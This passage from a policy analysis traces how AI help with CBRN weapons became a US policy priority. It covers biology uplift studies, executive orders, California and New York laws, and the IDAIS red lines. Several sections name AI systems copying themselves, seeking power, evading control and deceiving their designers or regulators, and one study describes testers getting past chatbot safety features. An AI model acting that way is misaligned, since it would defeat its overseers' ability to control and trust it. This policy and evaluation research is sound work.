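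Amodei was unusually explicit about why this risk should take priority over others. He sorted AI risks into three groups: those already present, such as bias and misinformation; those two to three years away, chiefly the misuse of biology; and long-term ones, including the possibility that autonomous systems threaten humanity as a whole. He thought the long-term risks were potentially real and had signed a public statement about them, but he considered them too "abstract and distant" to approach easily through policy and suggested working on nearer risks as practice. He proposed a regime of safety tests for new models that would give top priority to national security risks such as biology and would also check whether a system could escape control.

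The senators responded to the part he stressed. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported concern from both Democrats and Republicans. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists five senators as present, three Democrats and two Republicans. This fits both the legibility explanation and the psychological one, because both parties already considered the danger of a biological attack the government's responsibility.

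### The availability heuristic

The psychological explanation draws on the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named it in *Availability*, where they proposed that people often estimate how frequent or probable something is by "the ease with which relevant instances come to mind". This shortcut is usually sensible because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

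In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of the participants favoured first place for most of the letters. The median participant estimated that the letters were twice as common in first place as in third.

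No AI-assisted attack had occurred, so there was no frequency for people to misjudge. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of a seemingly unique event by constructing stories that lead from the present to the event, then considering how plausible the stories are or how hard they are to produce. They also suggested that people mainly consider the simplest stories, and that one compelling story can make an event seem probable and keep people from considering others. The part of their paper that applies to AI risks is conjecture, supported by everyday examples rather than experiments.

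The weapons story is simple. It has a villain who already wanted to kill people before any AI was involved, a weapon that officials already know and fear, and a death toll that listeners can estimate from experience. Soice and colleagues supplied a death toll by noting that COVID-19 had killed at least 20 million people, considerably more than a large nuclear device would kill in a major city. Casagrande's box simplified the story further by reducing it to an object that a person could hold.

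In a loss-of-control scenario, no one in particular intends the harm, the means might be anything the system can reach, and estimates of deaths run from none to everyone. Anyone describing such a scenario also has to explain why the system would act against the people running it, which involves several factors changing at once. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were especially bad at imagining such processes.

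However, films have made runaway machines very vivid. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a film could raise people's estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear war, so decades of films about runaway machines should have strengthened the case for loss of control as a trigger. Yet Amodei worried that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction. For policy, it may therefore matter more whether officials can picture an event without feeling foolish, which depends partly on what their institutions already take seriously. If so, ease of imagining is harder to separate from legibility than the two names suggest.

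### Measured uplift, 2024 to 2026

Two controlled studies appeared in January 2024, after President Biden had issued his executive order on AI in October 2023. The first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), asked teams at RAND to plan a biological attack. All the teams had internet access, and some also had one of two chatbots. RAND reported that the chatbots did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. No team produced a plan that the judges thought likely to succeed.

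The RAND study was small, with fifteen groups of three people spread over four scenarios. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to a group that RAND added partway through because other teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Its members had long experience with language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Who was on a team probably mattered more than whether the team had a chatbot. An average over ordinary teams could therefore understate what a skilled user might gain, although the added group's score may also reflect its members' skill at reading scientific literature.

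The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' mean accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their gain is not an estimate of what the public product offered.

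Critics disputed the statistics. OpenAI had applied a correction that raised the threshold for statistical significance, and according to Walsh the results would have been significant without it. Either choice is defensible. A correction guards against false alarms when researchers make many comparisons, but here a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI called the gains at most mild and said it did not know what size of gain would matter. Both studies also measured planning or access to information rather than success in building anything, and the models they tested are long out of date.

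Evidence about knowledge then grew much stronger. In 2025, Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical troubleshooting questions that virologists normally learn to answer in the lab. The best model tested scored about 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tests, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also outscored the experts.

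These results only partly answer doubts like von Csefalvay's, since a person can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the work itself. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

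The main measure was how many people in each group completed a core sequence of three tasks. Before the results were in, the team had made assumptions about this number, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted it.

| Share completing the core sequence | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
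| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The uplift on this measure was minus 1.4 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate. They had also expected the internet group to succeed nearly twice as often as it did, so part of their error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners, with or without AI. The forecast therefore suggests, but does not clearly show, that informed people overestimated a danger they could easily picture.

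Nine of the 153 people succeeded, too few for a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. When the team pooled all the tasks afterwards, its best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large benefit looks unlikely for this kind of user.

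The participants' opinions fit that reading. Over the weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows beginners what to do with their hands.

The trial ran just as Amodei's two-to-three-year window opened, and its result complicates his prediction without refuting it. He predicted that models would supply missing knowledge, and on the written tests they increasingly did. Novices still failed in the laboratory, which suggests that they lacked more than knowledge. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and developers have since said that some newer ones have reached, or might have reached, their thresholds for biological risk. Hong and colleagues warned against treating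 their result as a worst case, because later tools make fewer errors and users are gaining practice. The trial also did not cover people with some training, who might gain more than beginners.

### Whether policy ran ahead of proof

Critics had questioned the evidence from the beginning. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She argued that regulating access to the software could be premature without evidence that it could readily lead to a weapon. Four years later Hong and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, wrote that policy discussions had "relied primarily on theoretical projections". The order of events supports them, since the senators raised the alarm six months before the first controlled studies.

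The usual reply is that a threshold has to be set before the harm occurs. Amodei told the Senate that policy should aim at where the technology would be in two or three years. According to DailyAI, Christopher Mouton, who led the RAND study, said its result did not rule out a future model closing the gap. OpenAI presented its own test as a possible tripwire.

The slow pace of research strengthens this reply. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and one of the companies had released a new flagship model before the sessions ended. A regulator who waited for a conclusive trial would always be setting rules for models that people had stopped using. An actual attack would also provide conclusive evidence, but only after the harm was done.

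Whether the reply succeeds depends on the policy. Lack of proof is a weak objection to a capability threshold, which requires little beyond testing if no model ever reaches it. It is a much stronger objection to measures that impose burdens immediately. Urbina and his colleagues proposed waiting lists and credential checks for drug-discovery software. Soice and colleagues proposed removing a small share of biology papers, under 1 percent of one large database, from training data, and admitted that this would make models less useful to some researchers. Proposals like these need evidence that the danger is real now, or at least close, and the public evidence in 2023 was limited.

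Prudence can justify the weapons item, but it applies equally to loss of control and so cannot explain why weapons got more attention.

### What the timing supports

Alarm followed a set of vivid demonstrations and preceded the first controlled measurements, as the ease-of-imagining explanation predicts. Amodei's testimony is the strongest support for that explanation, because he said openly that abstract risks are hard to handle through policy and that he wanted the senators to concentrate on a nearer one. But he also expected dangerous biological assistance within three years and placed loss of control further off. That difference in timing could have been enough to rank the risks the same way, regardless of how easy they were to imagine.

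Some official interest also came before the demonstrations. The organisers of the Swiss conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in 2020 because they already monitored new science for weapons risks. Amodei noted in his written testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had mentioned similar concerns to the Senate in March 2023, before the classroom exercise was public. The demonstrations therefore reached an audience already looking for this kind of danger, as the legibility explanation would predict. Amodei had no comparable officials to brief about systems escaping control.

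The US National Institutes of Health had supported the development of the drug company's software. RAND did take money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI, but then published a result that weakened the case for alarm. This is further evidence against the charge that the foundation was buying a conclusion.

Vividness is weakest at explaining why the attention lasted. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, seeing an overturned car at the roadside raises a driver's sense of danger only for a while. Congress stayed interested despite two null results in early 2024. A House subcommittee held a hearing on biosecurity, AI and biology in December 2025, where Jassi Pannu testified for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (*Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, 2025), and the White House was again rebuilding its biodefences the following summer. New test scores probably renewed the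 concern, as did offices whose job was to follow it. The demonstrations may explain why weapons assistance became prominent in 2023, but it stayed prominent after the most direct tests of the time had failed to show the danger.

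## How the United States government adopted the CBRN category

The US government had treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one field for many years before anyone asked whether a chatbot could help build one. When officials in Washington took up that question in 2023, they could assign it to people who already had budgets, legal powers and security clearances.

### Offices, money and laws before 2023

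Kirstjen Nielsen, then secretary of homeland security, founded the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in December 2017. A year later the Senate unanimously approved a bill establishing it in law, according to HSToday. The law gave the new office all the staff, budget and assets of two older offices, one for detecting nuclear material and one for health, according to LegiScan's summary, *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018* (2018). Plutonium and anthrax have little in common scientifically, but the law made one office responsible for both because a terrorist might want either, and either could kill many people.

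The office had about $430 million in the 2023 fiscal year, compared with more than $20 billion for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. The Project BioShield Act of 2004, which the Senate passed 99 to 0, had also set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments to use after an attack. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) noted that leaders of both parties had invested in biosecurity for two decades. They recommended adding AI to the federal guidance on risky biological research, nearly all of which was written before the recent advances in AI.

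Criminal law already covered help with these weapons too. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 allows a life sentence for anyone who makes a biological weapon or "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". A 1999 law is closer to the AI case. It forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to make one, if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. Both laws depend on what the helper knew, so, like the treaties, they leave a gap for a developer who has never heard of the user. But a rule against AI weapons assistance would extend a familiar offence.

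An official who heard Casagrande's briefing in the spring of 2023 and wanted to act could have asked Homeland Security to assess the threat, the Energy Department's laboratories to test models against classified knowledge, and the health department to press DNA suppliers to check their customers. Each department already did related work under the oversight of congressional committees. For example, *Senate Report 118-124* and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Report 117-650* show that committees in both chambers were considering bills on the weapons office in 2022 and 2023.

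If the same official had instead read a worrying paper about models that copy themselves to other computers, she would have found no statute that named the danger and no agency with money for it. The closest fit was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January, but it writes standards and had no power over developers. She could have argued for a new office, but creating one takes much longer than sending a memo to an existing office.

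The US government also had offices that dealt with cyberattacks, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Legibility is therefore a reason to expect American documents to feature both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but not to expect one ahead of the other.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei's Senate testimony, seven AI companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to have people attack new models deliberately to find their flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. The companies promised to give significant attention to five areas, in this order:

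- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lowering the barriers to developing or using weapons;
- cyber capabilities;
- the effects of models using tools, including control of physical systems;
- models' capacity to copy themselves;
- societal risks, such as bias.

The commitment listed weapons first among the abilities companies had to look for, but it contained no trigger, because it required no particular action if a company found such an ability. It also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The weapons area omitted nuclear weapons, which suggests that the drafters had not simply copied the standard category.

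Eight more companies joined in September. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) still listed weapons first but called for attention to each area only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case". This meant that a company selling image-editing software, for example, could reasonably leave out pathogens.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States government adopted the complete CBRN category on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model", borrowing "dual-use" from export officials, who apply it to goods with both civilian and military uses. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and is useful in many contexts. It also performs very well, or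 could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful automated cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. In notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained that retraining costing a few hundred dollars can often remove such safeguards.

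The definition included all three dangers, but only two had their own section of the order. Section 4.4 is about AI and CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons and to recommend rules to the president. The secretary of defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and the White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Section 4.3 set tasks on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for Homeland Security, Defense and the Treasury. No section was devoted to evading human control, which came up again mainly as self-replication. Until NIST issued guidance, developers had to report their test results on four topics, of which biological weapons came first and self-replication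 last.

The sequence in which the dangers were listed also varied by department. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, had to build tools for detecting a model's dangerous outputs, and its list puts nuclear threats first and biological and chemical ones further down. This small detail fits the idea that the drafters matched dangers to the agencies that already handled them.

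Biology also received a lower reporting threshold. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level above the known models of the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Chemical data had no such threshold, although the best-known demonstration of AI-designed weapons, by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had involved chemical weapons.

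A defender of the order would be partly right to say that general safety testing would have covered loss of control anyway. Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. In October 2024 a White House national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), directed the institute to test models for malicious autonomous behaviour as well as for help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control therefore had an office within a year of the order, though a young and poorly funded one, so the order's failure to assign it one delayed official work on the subject but did not rule it out.

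### Revocation and return

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the legal basis for making developers report their test results. The National Academies still published the biosecurity study in March 2025, and found that existing biological design tools could not create a new virus from scratch.

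Concern about AI help with weapons returned to federal policy within five months. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not include autonomous behaviour among its examples, perhaps because the new leadership did not consider that risk demonstrable.

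The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, called for the government to evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, naming cyberattacks first, then CBRN weapons and explosives. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the plan's warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan also kept the idea that institutions receiving federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It did not restore compulsory reporting. It put research on controlling AI systems under technical investment rather than among the national security risks.

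This is good evidence for the legibility explanation. The new administration discarded its predecessor's order on the first day, yet its own plan described the same weapons in nearly the same words. But the plan moved cyberattacks ahead of weapons. The staffing record also supports the explanation less well than the documents do. The Philadelphia Inquirer described staff losses at the White House, and the administration's 2026 budget request proposed closing the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and distributing its work within Homeland Security.

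By the summer of 2026, different officials were responsible for AI's cybersecurity and biological risks. In June the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models", which developers can give the government access to under a voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's order, though the new order's most developed provisions concern cybersecurity. Biology went to the White House science office, which is to convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between life-sciences research and AI under a July policy on high-risk research in the field. Nextgov notes that the policy does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI. Outside government, the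 Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI as its sixteenth technology priority that same month.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, and that Trump prefers this term. Each company agreed to monitor its models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Commerce Department had listed the same three areas in the same order in June 2025. The clause does not use the word "weapon" or mention radiological or nuclear threats.

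The same sentence, as The Western Journal quotes it, also commits the companies to preventing their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, while requiring them only to monitor biological and chemical risks. The part of the accord closest to a red line therefore concerns AI systems acting outside their instructions. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. It also says the accord followed reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, which probably explains the hacking clause. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single method of testing, so two companies could monitor for chemical threats in different ways and both comply.

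### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

If both parties recognise AI help with mass-casualty weapons as a problem, it should appear in bills with sponsors from both parties and in the laws of both Democratic-controlled and Republican-controlled states. The record supports the prediction about bills better than the one about state laws.

| Text | Status | Size of harm | Place of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
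| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | Proposal, April 2024 | No number | Three of the four risks |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | "Mass casualties", or $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | First of four |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced, September 2025 | No number | Second, after loss of control |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | First of three |
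| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Later amended | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | First of two |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | In force from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | First of three |

In April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King published a framework for what they called "extreme" AI risks. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and so left out loss of control. The senators had not decided who should oversee developers and suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency. That December they and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill, which lapsed when the Congress ended two weeks later.

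The main counterexample is a bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Its definition of an adverse incident puts a "loss-of-control scenario" first and the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon second. The definition does not list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two senators evidently agree that loss of control is a danger, but their bill would still give the testing programme to the Energy Department, which already had weapons laboratories and staff used to secret work.

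SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, listed the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties" first in its definition of "critical harm". The definition then listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom did not dispute the weapons item when he vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it regulated models by their cost and computing power rather than by how people used them.

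SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It lists three ways a model can contribute, the first of which is giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The other two are carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is a rough test of uplift, measured against what people can already find in public libraries and on the internet.

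New York's RAISE Act originally defined critical harm as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a CBRN weapon or by a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version largely adopts California's definition. The change halved the casualty threshold and added evasion of control as a separate item.

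These numbers fit poorly with the scale-of-harm explanation. Fifty is about the toll of a full coach crashing, far below that of a pandemic, and the same figure applies to weapons, autonomous crimes and evasion of control. If legislators had ranked dangers by expected deaths, they would have had little reason to treat chemical weapons the same as nuclear ones. They seem to have adopted the whole category first and then attached a number to it.

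Lawmakers in both states kept the weapons item through every revision but dropped its strongest consequence, a ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the RAISE Act as first passed contained a similar ban. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer can violate either law by concealing a dangerous capability or breaking its published promises, but neither law requires it to stop training a model that develops such a capability.

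Democrats controlled the legislatures in both California and New York, so these laws do not show that the parties agree, although the RAISE Act met almost no opposition from Republicans in the New York Senate. Texas's Republican legislature passed a general AI law in 2025 that prohibits, among other things, social scoring by government and systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, but the law does not mention CBRN weapons. A state with no tradition of regulating such weapons may see them as a federal matter.

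The White House accepted that AI could help make weapons but still opposed letting each state regulate AI developers. Its *Executive Order 14365* (2025) criticized the states for creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The order called for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety but no named exception for catastrophic risk.

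### The funding-network account

A Politico investigation in October 2023 gave a different account of how these subjects reached Washington. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen three senators to help him with AI legislation. Each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Blumenthal had one too, who had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND.

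RAND provides the most direct link to legislation. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. That September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, with biosecurity prominent among them, and Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later Romney published the framework on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. This sequence fits the account, though it doesn't prove that Alstott gave Romney the idea.

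The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, that makes a stronger claim about the executive order. Cruz cited a second Politico story, from December 2023, and wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the tests, the reporting rules and the CBRN tasks. He added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. Much of the letter is about alleged censorship, and it wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND did not deny helping, and its spokesman said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), he said that RAND's purpose was to research important subjects and share that research.

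The people and organisations Politico named rejected the charge of undue influence. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said the foundation had no active role in selecting or placing Horizon's fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed a range of views. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

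The dispute continued after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny had brought a Georgetown colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House while Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The article's main example of his influence is restricting chip exports to China, which has little to do with AI help with weapons.

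The network clearly had access, and RAND's drafts probably explain some of the detail in section 4. It is less clear that the network explains why weapons came first. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Critics in Politico's report complained that Open Philanthropy wanted Washington to worry about human extinction and machines taking over. If the foundation had set the priorities, loss of control should have come first in the executive order, or at least had an office assigned to it. Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity, so a supporter of the account can reply that weapons were the part of its programme that officials were most ready to accept. But that reply relies on the legibility explanation to account for what officials were ready to accept.

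The events of 2025 fit this account less well. Trump's party had spent a year attacking the network, and his administration revoked the order that RAND had helped to draft, but six months later the administration included CBRN weapons in its own plan. Perhaps the network's ideas had by then become routine among officials who no longer needed its fellows. In that case, the funding may explain why Washington addressed the risk of AI helping people build weapons as early as 2023, but the CBRN category was much older. The Senate voted unanimously for BioShield more than a decade before Open Philanthropy made its first large grants on AI.

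## The Beijing scientists' statement of 2024 and the US–China question

Officials in Washington fitted AI into categories and offices they already had. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had no departments to assign, so they were freer to list dangers in any order. Their list is the best-known evidence that Chinese and Western experts agree on ruling out AI help with weapons. The evidence that the US and Chinese governments agree on this is weaker.

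### Who met and who listened

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of scientists and governance experts, mainly from China, North America and Britain. Four computer scientists convened the first: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, has supported the series.

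The first dialogue took place near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), warned that advanced systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". It listed this risk after misinformation and before escape from human control. The signatories had not yet agreed what the red lines were, but they wanted governments to define them and to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

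The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, co-hosted the second dialogue in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Twenty-four experts signed the resulting statement, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, although neither had previously expressed much concern about such risks. Concordia AI noted that their signatures did not commit either company to anything.

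On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name the officials or specify which red lines they were enthusiastic about. Zhang Ya-Qin later went further, saying in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when making policy. He helped found the dialogues and gave no example, so this is only modest evidence of influence.

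### The five red lines

IDAIS listed the red lines in this order:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not duplicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved the step and help with it. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
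4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Deception had to come last in the statement because its definition refers to "the preceding red lines", but the order of the other items was not fixed in this way. Weapons assistance is the only item that depends on a person who wants to do harm. It could have come first, but the scientists began with two dangers that can arise without such a person. Their cyberattack item also concerns a system acting by itself, so a criminal who used an AI model to write one piece of a computer virus would not cross that line.

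The weapons item is also the only one that cites existing treaties. The scientists therefore didn't have to define a biological or chemical weapon, whereas they had no similar source for how much power is "undue". But the reference suits its purpose poorly, because only states can violate the two conventions. The wording on weapons of mass destruction does cover terrorists, but only when they are designing a weapon. Under a strict reading, a model could help a terrorist buy, grow and spread a known pathogen without crossing the line. The scientists surely did not intend that, and a regulator would have to rewrite the rule.

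The phrase "substantially increase" is also hard to apply, because the statement gives no baseline for measuring the increase. An evaluator would not need a baseline to test whether a model copies itself to another computer.

These details give the treaty-precedent explanation mixed support. The red line on power seeking has no treaty behind it and is vague, as that explanation predicts. The one on self-replication has no treaty either, but it is about as clear as the weapons red line, was published on the same day and is listed first. The conventions gave the weapons red line some authority but didn't make it more precise or more important than the others.

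The enforcement plan applied equally to all five red lines. Governments would register large models and training runs and open their markets only to countries whose rules had passed an international audit. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems could not cross any of the red lines. The plan did not include the demand for immediate shutdown from the first dialogue.

### How the press reordered the list

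The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* said near the top that the scientists had identified red lines "including around the making of bioweapons and launching cyber attacks". It mentioned self-copying and power seeking near the end and did not mention deception. The word "bioweapons" was the newspaper's. The scientists had referred to weapons of mass destruction and the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

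Other outlets repeated this version. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* quoted the opening, and Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* paraphrased it. Anyone who read only these summaries could reasonably have concluded that bioweapons were the scientists' main concern.

Technology journalists covered the same statement in different ways. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) kept the scientists' order and included deception. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) put self-improving and self-duplicating AI ahead of weapons in its summary.

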